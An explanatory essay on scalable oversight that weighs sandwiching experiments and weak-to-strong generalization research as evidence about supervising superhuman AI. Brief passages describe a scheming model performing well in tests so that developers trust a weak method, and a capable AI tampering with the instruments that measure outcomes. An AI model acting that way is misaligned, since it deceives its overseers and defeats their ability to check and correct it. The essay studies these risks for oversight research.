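# Whether laboratory analogies can stand in for superhuman oversight

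## Why oversight of superhuman AI is tested by analogy

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the supervised task. The overseer, the person or model that judges, labels or guides another model's work, has to give reliable guidance on work it could not do itself and may be unable to check. In the extreme case, a superhuman model outperforms all human experts on a task, so no person can reliably check its work. Researchers study that case almost entirely through stand-ins. They pair a capable model with a weaker overseer, on a task where someone else holds the correct answers, and measure how much good work the overseer can get out of the model. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much anyone can learn about superhuman models from these results.

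### Training that depends on human judgement

Developers steer present-day language models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes its usual form. People read several responses to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers train a separate model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then train the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This works very well as long as those people can tell good behaviour from bad, but their mistakes carry through to every later step. If they regularly prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the reward model learns to score fluency highly, and training pushes the assistant towards it.

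A mild version of this problem has already occurred. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the posters' own, but when the researchers optimised too hard against the reward model, the summaries became repetitive and offensive. The researchers had to add a penalty for straying too far from the human examples. They could fix the problem because anyone who read the summaries could see that they were bad.

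People can't correct a model if they can't judge its output. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reader could tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives a more ordinary example, a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who does not understand the science has no good way to tell the model how to improve.

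The oversight problem arises in what Cotra calls "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or summarising research, for which no one can write down a rule that scores the work. Superhuman skill alone does not create it. Cotra points to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program, which probably makes moves that top players could not recognise as good. Nobody needs to judge those moves, because the rules of Go settle who won, and the result of each game is all the training signal the program needs.

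Her own example is health advice from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of the time. The model had been trained on a vast amount of text about illnesses and remedies, probably enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. The medical knowledge seemed to be in the model, and the difficulty was getting it out when the overseers had less of that knowledge and so could not tell whether they had succeeded.

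### Why nobody can run the test directly

The obvious way to find out whether an oversight method works on superhuman models is to try it on one. In the 2022 Anthropic study *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues wrote that researchers could not do this, partly because no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. Models have improved a great deal since then, and that obstacle is shrinking.

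The other obstacle will not shrink, because a test needs known correct answers. Burns and colleagues note that there will be no correct labels for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate. Researchers could apply an oversight method to these tasks, but they could not score it. If overseers were satisfied with a superhuman model's work, their satisfaction would look the same whether the method had drawn out the model's best effort or the model had learned what satisfies overseers.

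Waiting to see what an AI's work does in the world can reveal mistakes, as it does with many bad designs, but it is slow, and a sufficiently capable system could make a mistake that nobody gets to correct. According to Bowman and colleagues, a chief advantage of laboratory experiments is that experts catch the overseers' errors before those errors have consequences outside the lab.

### The four roles in every stand-in experiment

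Each experiment of this kind has an overseer, a strong model (the more capable model under oversight), a task, and a checker. The checker is a source of correct answers that the overseer never sees, such as a panel of experts, an answer key or a formal proof. Researchers use it to score the outcome.

A small example, with invented numbers, shows what the checker contributes. Cotra suggests English–French translation, so suppose the task is to translate a hundred French sentences into English. The overseers speak English and have only a dictionary for the French. The strong model could translate well but does not reliably do so, and two bilingual translators act as the checker. With a plain request, the model gets 60 sentences right. The overseers then ask it to explain each doubtful phrase several times, and they accept a translation only when the explanations agree. They approve 95 of the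 hundred. The translators mark the same sentences and find 75 correct. They also train a copy of the model themselves, using all their knowledge of French, and that copy gets 90 right.

The experimenters learn from these figures that the method helped, raising the result from 60 to 75, which is half of the improvement that expert supervision could achieve. They also learn that the overseers were far too confident, because at least 20 of the translations they approved were wrong. Without the translators, the experimenters would have only the number of translations the overseers approved, 95.

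Cotra named the arrangement "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the overseers and that of the experts. In the OpenAI experiment a small model takes the place of the human overseer. Set beside the situation they stand in for, the designs look like this:

| Setting | Overseer | Strong model | Task | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, as Cotra proposes | People who know one of the two languages | A translation model | English–French translation | People fluent in both |
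| Bowman and colleagues | Hired participants without specialist knowledge | A chat assistant | Exam questions; questions on a long story, under a time limit | Answer keys |
| Burns and colleagues | A small language model | A much larger one | Language tasks, chess puzzles, predicting people's preferences | Correct labels |
| The superhuman case | People | A model better than every expert | For instance, a million lines of code | Nobody |

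The overseer can give critiques instead of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model critiques the strong model's answer, and the strong model revises the answer in response.

The checker is useful only if its answers don't influence the method. Burns and colleagues compared their results with the correct labels many times while improving their techniques, which could have tuned the techniques to those particular tests. As a safeguard, they held back GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of their language tasks. Cotra also asks that a method not rely on the researchers' own understanding of the subject in ways that would fail elsewhere. Bowman and colleagues aim for a method reliable enough to work on the first attempt, so that the experts become unnecessary. A method has to meet that standard to be useful where no experts are available.

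### The argument from the laboratory to superhuman models

Suppose a weak overseer uses a method to get good work from a strong model, and the checker confirms that the work is good. We would still need five further premises to conclude that humans could use the same method on a superhuman model.

1. Errors: the laboratory overseer makes the kinds of mistakes that humans would make in overseeing a superhuman model.
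2. Knowledge: the strong model holds its knowledge in a form similar to the form in which a superhuman model would hold its own.
3. Tasks: the tasks that someone can check resemble the tasks that nobody can check, in whatever respects matter to the method.
4. Gap: the result survives a larger capability gap, that is, a larger difference in ability between overseer and overseen.
5. Cooperation: the strong model behaves in the test as it would outside it.

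Therefore the method will work on superhuman models.

The errors premise matters because a strong model can learn its overseer's mistakes. If an overseer in the translation example misjudges one sentence in five at random, the mistakes follow no pattern, and the correct translation remains the easiest rule for the model to learn. But if the overseer always approves "actually" for the French *actuellement*, which means "currently", the model can learn that mistake as a rule. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* lists supervision that is "systematically wrong" among the limits on this line of work. Burns and colleagues concede that small models may make different mistakes from the ones humans will make. They add that future models are likely to be very good at predicting what people think and say, and hence at copying human mistakes.

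The knowledge premise concerns where the strong model's ability came from. Before developers fine-tune a language model, they pretrain it on a huge amount of mostly human writing. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that this writing included, in some form, simple science questions like those in one of their tests, so the model had already seen people perform the task well. No one will have written down similar examples of superhuman performance, and abilities that a model acquired by other routes may be harder to draw out. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports, from tests on hundreds of model checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of training), that strong models outperform their weak supervisors only after enough pretraining.

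The design of the experiments works against the tasks premise. Every laboratory task has an answer that somebody can check, but experimenters want to use the method on tasks where nobody can. The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI on a related difficulty. He writes that as machines become smarter, they encounter situations increasingly unlike their training, and the values they learned there can fail to carry over.

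An experimenter can choose how much weaker to make the overseer, but nobody knows which choice matches the future. In the analogy described in *Protocol evaluations*, a post on how to test safety methods, weak overseers in the laboratory are to expert checkers as expert overseers in real use are to "actual goodness". The post warns that the two halves might match quite poorly, in particular because it is unclear how weak the weak overseers should be.

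The cooperation premise fails if the strong model is scheming, meaning that it behaves well in tests or training so it can pursue other goals later. If such a model could tell it was in an experiment, it would have good reason to do excellent work so that its developers would trust a poor method. *Protocol evaluations* concludes that these experiments estimate how useful a method is if the model is not scheming, but provide little evidence of how useful it is otherwise.

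If one of the premises is false, the method may still work on superhuman models, but its success in the laboratory is no longer a good reason to expect that. Failure in the laboratory is more informative. Most of the differences that Burns and colleagues discuss make the laboratory easier than the real case, so a method that struggles there gives little reason to hope it will work on superhuman models. They reason this way when they take the weak results of plain fine-tuning as evidence that RLHF will scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

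### Empiricists and theorists

Empiricists want practice and feedback now. Cotra argues that engineering usually advances by building prototypes and improving them. She expects details to matter, such as who acts as judge, how much training the judges get and how researchers combine their verdicts, and she thinks researchers can learn these only by doing the work. She would also like them to first encounter serious failures in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, while there is time to study them. These empiricists know that the analogy is imperfect. Burns and colleagues list its disanalogies (differences between the experiment and the superhuman case that could change the result) and treat reducing that list, item by item, as a research programme. The blogger Nicholas Decker, whom Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* (2026) quotes at length, makes a more sweeping version of the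 argument. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers find and fix each fault without a grand theory of crashes.

Theorists doubt one or more of the premises, and they usually doubt that more experiments of the same kind would settle the matter. The reply to Decker in the same post is a thought experiment in which slow-witted demons enslave him, beat him for his mistakes and escape attempts, and are soon content with his work. They then plan to clone him and his friends by the million and make the clones stronger than the demons are. His record of good behaviour under supervision was real, but it is a poor guide to what the clones would do. Other theorists apply a worst-case standard, under which a method must work for any model consistent with what we know, including the most harmful one. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues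 that no one can verify a clever scheme by trying it on AIs too stupid to kill us if the scheme fails.

The five premises are logically independent, and many people in the dispute accept some and reject others. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, thinks that current models are quite well aligned and that the problem will become substantially harder. Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF and now leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical backup plan in case present methods fail. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence. He seems to trust the method across a small gap but not a large one.

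Because the five premises are logically independent, moderate confidence in each also does not justify much confidence in the conclusion. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are statistically independent too, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The real figure could be higher, since the premises may tend to hold or fail together. For example, a wider gap might both introduce new kinds of human error and give the model more opportunity to deceive.

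## Sandwiching, where non-experts oversee and experts check

Sandwiching, as Cotra first proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, uses human overseers. Experts first train a copy of the model with their own demonstrations and feedback. Non-experts then try to train the model to perform as well as that copy, without help from the experts.

One of Cotra's examples is coding. Software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve puzzles, and people who can't program then try to get the same performance out of it. She expects them to need help, which could come from other models that explain technical terms or find and summarise relevant papers. Researchers could also split a problem into pieces that a non-expert can judge, or get the model to justify its work in terms the non-expert already understands. They could train the overseers too, and learn to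 tell the overseers' good judgements from their mistakes. Whatever the method, Cotra wants researchers to show that the human work would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times larger.

A company that only wanted a good coding model would hire engineers and skip the non-expert oversight. Cotra thinks the extra effort is worthwhile because it provides practice and early warning of serious failures, and she also hopes it will lead to a method that lasts. She finds it plausible that no method can meet the theorists' worst-case standard, but that one can work given how models actually generalise from their training. Experiments are a natural way to look for such a method.

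### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test in 2022, with a simplified design. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts.

The two tasks were multiple-choice. The first used MMLU, a set of questions mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The second used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. A story of that length takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find information in the story.

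A data-labelling company recruited five participants for each task. They answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant and a different 100 without it. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that often gave wrong answers. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer twice. After each question, the researchers showed them the correct answer.

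The percentages of correct answers were:

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored higher than people alone or the model alone, beating the model's best result by about ten points. That gain closed roughly 40% of the gap between the model's best result and the expert estimate on the exam questions, and 37% on the stories.

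The participants were overconfident in the answers they were most sure of. With the model's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, which is not far above their actual accuracy. But only 81% of the pooled answers they gave with 99% confidence were right. Some participants had accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they did not know enough to challenge them.

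Bowman and colleagues did not claim that chatting with a model would be good enough to oversee more capable ones. They pointed out that showing participants the correct answers removed one of the hardest parts of the real problem, which is knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. They also dropped one participant from each task who beat the model without help (scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories), because the model was not sandwiched between those two people and the experts. This was reasonable, but it made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless.

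### Whether the participants were overseeing the model

The participants who used the model may have scored well without doing much oversight. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from the 2022 experiment and found that participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they had gone beyond a single exchange with the assistant. The researchers took this to suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

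A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose participants knew some answers for certain and guessed among the four options on the rest. Their unaided score of 57.2% then implies that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they accepted the model's answer on everything else, and the model was right 57.2% of the time there, they would score 75.6%, close to their actual score of 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model probably did worse on the questions that people found hard. In that case, deference would produce a lower score, and the participants must have added something by questioning the model. Still, deference could explain most of the gain without any skill at catching the model's mistakes.

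The same calculation for the story questions gives 72.0%, and participants scored 76.8%. Here they could check the model against the story, by asking it for quotations and looking them up or by searching the text for a name it had mentioned. Recchia and colleagues also note that the simple strategy does not explain the story result.

The strategy gets worse as models improve, because it depends on people knowing things the model does not. With a superhuman model, people would know few such things and would defer to the model nearly all the time.

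Recchia and colleagues then ran a study in which the strategy could not help much. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and 71% of the time afterwards. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four, so participants would have reached 75% by accepting every direct answer.

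Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of follow-up questions, written by GPT-4, to help them test its answer. Freelancers with the lists were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the follow-up questions were likely to help.

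Ten more people did the same research without AI and were right 73% of the time. The two best of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result raises a problem for the design. A sandwiching experiment needs a model that is more capable than its overseers, and here people with a web browser did about as well as the model.

The most worrying result was that participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching the questions. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants who found support for any one of the model's claims may have taken it as support for the conclusion. The researchers offered later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not remove the effect.

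All of these participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Such warnings are a common safeguard. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for example, paid raters judge whether AI-written sentences are factual, and those who have an AI fact-checking assistant are told that it can make mistakes and that they should be critical of it. Recchia and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a warning is enough.

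Recchia and colleagues cite similar evidence from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Overseers of a superhuman model would be in the second situation. The experiments mostly tested everyday cooperation rather than methods built for oversight, so they are better evidence of what such a method must overcome than of whether one can exist.

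### Models in place of people

Experiments with people take weeks to set up, and a single question can take a participant tens of minutes. The researcher who led the 2022 experiment therefore suggested artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker language model plays the non-expert. Once the setup works, researchers can try a new oversight method in a few hours. They can also use more tasks, since any task that a deliberately limited model can't do alone will work.

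He saw a difficulty with his own idea. If the small and large models are versions of the same assistant, they may have the same goals. The small model's best strategy is then to hand over the task and accept whatever comes back. An experiment that rewards this strategy measures the large model's capability and provides little evidence about oversight.

Researchers could deliberately add a conflict between the model and its overseers. In debate, for example, one of the strong models has to argue for a wrong answer. Another suggestion was to have a weak chess program learn from a strong one that sometimes recommends random moves, or losing moves that look harmless to a weak player. Such a test may not capture anything specific to alignment, since learning from an adviser who is sometimes wrong is a problem in many fields.

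Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that real people don't solve this problem automatically. Their participants had good reason to want correct answers and no reason to trust the model blindly, yet they would have done slightly better by trusting it blindly than they did by conversing with it. Deference is hard to beat when a model is usually right and its overseer can't tell when it is wrong. As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten showing the judge the model's preferred answer and its argument for it.

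One commenter on artificial sandwiching raised a separate objection. They cared less about whether the strong model was misaligned than about how a person conveys their goals to it. A four-option question doesn't test this, because everyone already agrees that the overseer wants the correct option. Someone who asks for an essay or software wants many particular things, and the model has to find out what they are. The commenter thought a model could still play the person if researchers gave it a goal hidden from the strong model.

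Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a test much like this. They wrote detailed lists of software requirements based on real websites and treated each list as what a user wanted. The user begins with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site. The system then asks questions, which the user can answer by choosing or ranking options or by saying "don't know" or "don't care". It adjusts later questions to fit the answers. At the end, the strong model writes its own list of requirements, and the score is the share of the user's requirements that this list satisfies.

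With GPT-5 as the strong model, Zhou and colleagues' method scored 67%, compared with 50% for an ordinary conversation and 48% for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, working from the first request alone. The gain depended heavily on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method scored 62%, while Anthropic's coding tool scored 60% without asking the user anything. The largest improvement they report, 54%, is over an ordinary conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That baseline did worse than Google's coding tool did with no conversation.

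In these 37 cases, however, a language model played the user and another did the scoring. The only human user was a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases, and the score rose as that person answered more questions. A simulated user is also easier to serve than a real one in that it has the complete list of requirements, whereas a person who wants a website may not have decided most of them.

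The researchers also trained the questioning model on the simulated users' feedback, rewarding it when users said "don't care" less often, and its average score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding a reward from an evaluator that could see the hidden requirements raised the score to 55.9%, but this used the checker to help train the model, which is not allowed in sandwiching.

### What the human studies add to the argument

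Sandwiching with real people mainly strengthens the errors premise, because the overseers' mistakes are human ones. Some participants in these studies, for example, grew more sure of a wrong answer as they researched it, which is a systematic error. But a hired non-expert lacks knowledge that some other person has, whereas nobody would have the knowledge needed to check a superhuman model. Experts overseeing such a model may also make mistakes that non-experts don't make in the laboratory.

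The studies with people support the knowledge premise little more than tests with models alone do. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions like theirs are fairly common on the web, so their assistant had, to some extent, already learned the task. The tasks premise is no better supported, because sandwiching needs experts or an answer key to check the results.

Cotra does argue for the gap premise. If a method works for overseers at several levels of ability and on several subjects, and never uses the experts' own knowledge, she sees no particular reason for it to stop working when models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This is a reasonable argument for a small step but a much weaker one for a large step. It also relies on evidence that Bowman and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues don't provide, since neither study varied its overseers'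 expertise to see whether a method kept working.

For models that are already better than every expert, Cotra suggests comparing two groups of overseers who have the same AI assistance. If a model picked stocks better than any fund analyst, researchers could train one copy with feedback from assisted analysts and another with feedback from assisted ordinary people. If the method works, the two copies should behave alike, because the overseers' own expertise should no longer matter. They would also behave alike if the assistance misled both groups in the same way, so agreement would be weaker evidence than a check against known correct answers. She also suggests training a third copy on which stocks rose over the following year and comparing the others with it. She would not want to rely on outcomes for long, since a sufficiently capable AI could tamper with the instruments that measure them.

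Cotra concedes that her proposed projects are not designed to catch scheming. She expects milder forms of it to appear first, and thinks researchers doing this work would be well placed to study them. Experiments with people so far offer little evidence about scheming. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants ended 72 conversations with the right answer although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues expect that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was good at deception or consistently wrong.

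## Small models as supervisors of large ones

Sandwiching with people is slow, and much of what it measures is how people talk to a chatbot. Burns and colleagues replaced the people with a small language model, which labels a set of examples, and researchers then train a large model on those labels. This avoids the weakness of artificial sandwiching, because the small model never sees the large one's answers and so can't simply defer to them.

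The large model could learn to reproduce the small one's answers, including its mistakes, because the training rewards this. Burns and colleagues hoped it would instead use what it already knows. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should already have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels would only need to indicate that this is the question to answer.

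### The three training runs

The researchers split a dataset in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, using correct labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels the second half, getting some examples wrong. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on the second half with the weak supervisor's labels, and another copy of the large model on correct labels. The second copy's score, called the strong ceiling, estimates how well the large model could do under perfect supervision. The weak supervisor labels both easy and hard examples, whereas in a separate chess test the labels covered only easy puzzles.

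All three models take the same test, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) is:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to supervise the much larger Qwen-14B on science questions. GPT-2 got 64.7% right. Qwen-14B got 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on correct ones. Training on GPT-2's labels therefore closed 13.2 of the 28.7 points between the lowest and highest scores, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 46%.

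PGR is negative if the strong model ends up worse than its supervisor. It is also unreliable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling, because it is a ratio. If the gap is two points, a one-point chance difference in the strong model's score moves PGR by 50 percentage points. Even a PGR of 100% means only that the strong model does as well as it would if trained on correct labels, and it would still get 6.6% of the science questions wrong.

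### Results on language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues tested models related to GPT-4 on three kinds of task. The largest model had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers turned each into yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score 50%. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor at about GPT-2's level typically recovered about half the gap. The share recovered rose as either model got larger, and it stayed above 20% even with very weak supervisors.

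In chess, the strong model had to find the best next move in a puzzle. Performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only slightly smaller, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the strong model grew. Some strong models did worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's labels than with no fine-tuning. They had learned from many games between good players in pretraining, and training on poor labels made them lose some of that skill.

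The third task, reward modelling, was to predict which of several replies people preferred. The data were comparisons OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the two models were close in size.

Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train assistants, so this result bears most directly on the warning that RLHF will scale poorly. But Burns and colleagues did not train an assistant against their reward model. In the Reddit experiment that Cotra described, the reward model's flaws did their damage at that step, so the full process could go worse than a PGR of 10% suggests. On the other hand, the researchers could not explain why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. Human preferences may be hard to convey through weak labels, or the cause may be particular to this dataset.

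### Drawing out more of what the strong model knows

Burns and colleagues found a way to improve each task, but none of the methods worked on all three.

Plain fine-tuning pushes the strong model towards the weak label on every example, including the wrong ones. The auxiliary confidence loss changes the target of the training. The strong model now learns from a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer, rounded to a firm yes (1) or no (0):

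target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × strong model's rounded answer

Suppose the weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the strong model gives it 0.1, which rounds to 0. For the largest strong models, Burns and colleagues set α, the weight on the strong model's own rounded prediction, to 0.75. The training target is then 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, which favours "no" even though the weak label favoured "yes". They raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the strong model learned mainly from the weak labels at first.

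On the language tasks, this method raised the typical PGR to nearly 80% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor. Without it, the median for the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model was about 25%. The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the strong model was small. It also needs a cut-off for rounding answers to "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that exactly half the answers in each batch counted as "yes", to match their datasets, which they had balanced that way. They say this usually made little difference, but that it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers, which excludes writing programs.

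Bootstrapping, which crosses a large gap in several small steps, helped in chess. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels fresh data for a larger one still, and so on. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models and a new set of 50,000 puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final model, whereas with direct supervision it had levelled off. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Chess was the only one of the three where PGR clearly fell as the gap widened, so it was the only one where smaller steps could help much.

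For reward modelling, the researchers used generative finetuning. Before the strong model saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the dataset's conversations and replies, without telling it which replies people had preferred. This was meant to make the subject more prominent in the model's internal representations. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even though the strong ceiling got the same extra training. Because some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, the strong model may have picked up hints of good performance that a superhuman model would not get.

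Another of their experiments suggests that strong models learn more from weak labels than their answers show. The researchers used correct labels to train a simple classifier to read the answer from a strong model's internal activations. It averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks. When they fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels before training the classifier, the average rose to 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answer easier to find inside the model, although finding it still required some correct labels.

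### Replications with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the experiment with a half-billion-parameter model supervising Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters. The strong model beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models.

EleutherAI had much less success when it tried to improve on plain fine-tuning. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough to be due to chance. Retraining a fresh copy of the strong model on the first copy's answers didn't consistently help, and neither did removing examples where the weak label looked suspicious. EleutherAI notes that the confidence loss may only help with larger models, since Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit at these sizes.

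The experiment by Lang, Huang and Li shows how much the effect can vary between tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-2 as supervisor and Qwen-14B as the strong model:

| | Science questions | Yes/no questions on a passage | Common-sense reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Strong model, plain fine-tuning | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Strong model, confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
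| Strong model, selective labels | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

On the yes/no questions, plain fine-tuning recovered 4% of the performance gap (a PGR of 4%). The confidence loss left the strong model worse than its supervisor, with a PGR of −11%. The loss reinforces the strong model's existing predictions, so it can reinforce mistakes. With a better supervisor, a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the loss raised PGR on the same questions from 18% to 33%.

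The "selective labels" in the table are Lang, Huang and Li's own method. They train the strong model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If it probably does, they use its answer as the label. Otherwise they use the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The method did best on all three tasks, but recovered only 15% of the gap on the yes/no questions. The researchers trained the model to predict what it knows using correct answers from other datasets. That may be fair, since human overseers will have correct answers to some questions. But it assumes that the model's ability to predict what it knows carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't.

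Because the results varied so much, EleutherAI concluded that people overseeing a superhuman model would need a trusted set of test questions, which weak supervision can't provide by itself, to check whether the model had learned the right thing.

### Why a strong model can beat its supervisor

EleutherAI offers an informal explanation. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rule than for the correct one, because the flawed rule produced them. But the strong model starts with a strong bias toward the correct rule, and limited training doesn't overcome it. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) formalize a similar idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where the effect occurs when the strong model can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors.

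Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove how large the gain must be in a simple case, where each answer is a number and the error is the average squared distance from the truth. They define the misfit as the average squared distance between the strong model's answers, after training, and the weak labels. Their theorem is:

strong model's error ≤ weak supervisor's error − misfit

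An invented example shows why. Flour costs €1 per kilo, and the weak supervisor labels bags of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilos with prices of €2, €1, €3 and €5. The strong model can learn only a fixed price per kilo, and the one that best fits these labels is €1.10. The supervisor's average squared error is 0.75 and the misfit is 0.675, so by the theorem the strong model's error is at most 0.075, which is exactly what it is. The strong model avoids most of the supervisor's error because it cannot reproduce the erratic prices.

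The proof uses the same idea as Pythagoras' theorem. The strong model's answers are as close as it can get to the weak labels, and it could also have given the true answers. In the triangle formed by the labels, the strong model's answers and the truth, the angle at the strong model's answers is at least a right angle, so the squared distance from the labels to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

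If the supervisor instead charges €1.20 per kilo for every bag, the strong model learns to charge the same, so the misfit is zero and the strong model inherits the whole error. This is the danger behind the errors premise. Burns and colleagues found that strong models copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, although larger models copied fewer.

The guarantee also weakens if the strong model can't learn the true rule, or if there are too few weak labels. It requires that any blend of two rules the strong model could learn is also one it could learn. That holds when researchers retrain only the last layer of a network, but may not hold when they retrain all of it. Charikar and colleagues expect a similar relationship for yes/no tasks, with additional error terms, but have not proved one.

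A later paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), combines these complications into a leftover term, and the strong model is guaranteed to beat its supervisor only if the misfit is larger than that term. Disagreement alone is therefore not a good sign, since a strong model that answered at random would also disagree with its supervisor. People overseeing a superhuman model could measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the model could learn to give them.

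Other theorists have found that a strong model can improve on its supervisor even when it could copy the supervisor perfectly. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a simplified mathematical model in which the supervisor is barely better than guessing. The strong model's accuracy approaches 100% with enough weak labels but is no better than guessing with too few. It succeeds because pretraining has made the relevant feature stand out, so the small amount of signal in each label adds up across many labels.

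More training does not always help. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a small neural network and find that, when data are plentiful, the strong model corrects its supervisor's mistakes early in training. If training continues until the model fits every label, its error rises almost back to the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues saw a milder version of this in practice. When they stopped training at the point where the strong model did best on the correct labels, PGR on the language tasks was about 10 points higher than when they used the weak labels to decide when to stop. This isn't a legitimate method, because it uses the correct labels, but it shows how much the result can depend on when training ends.

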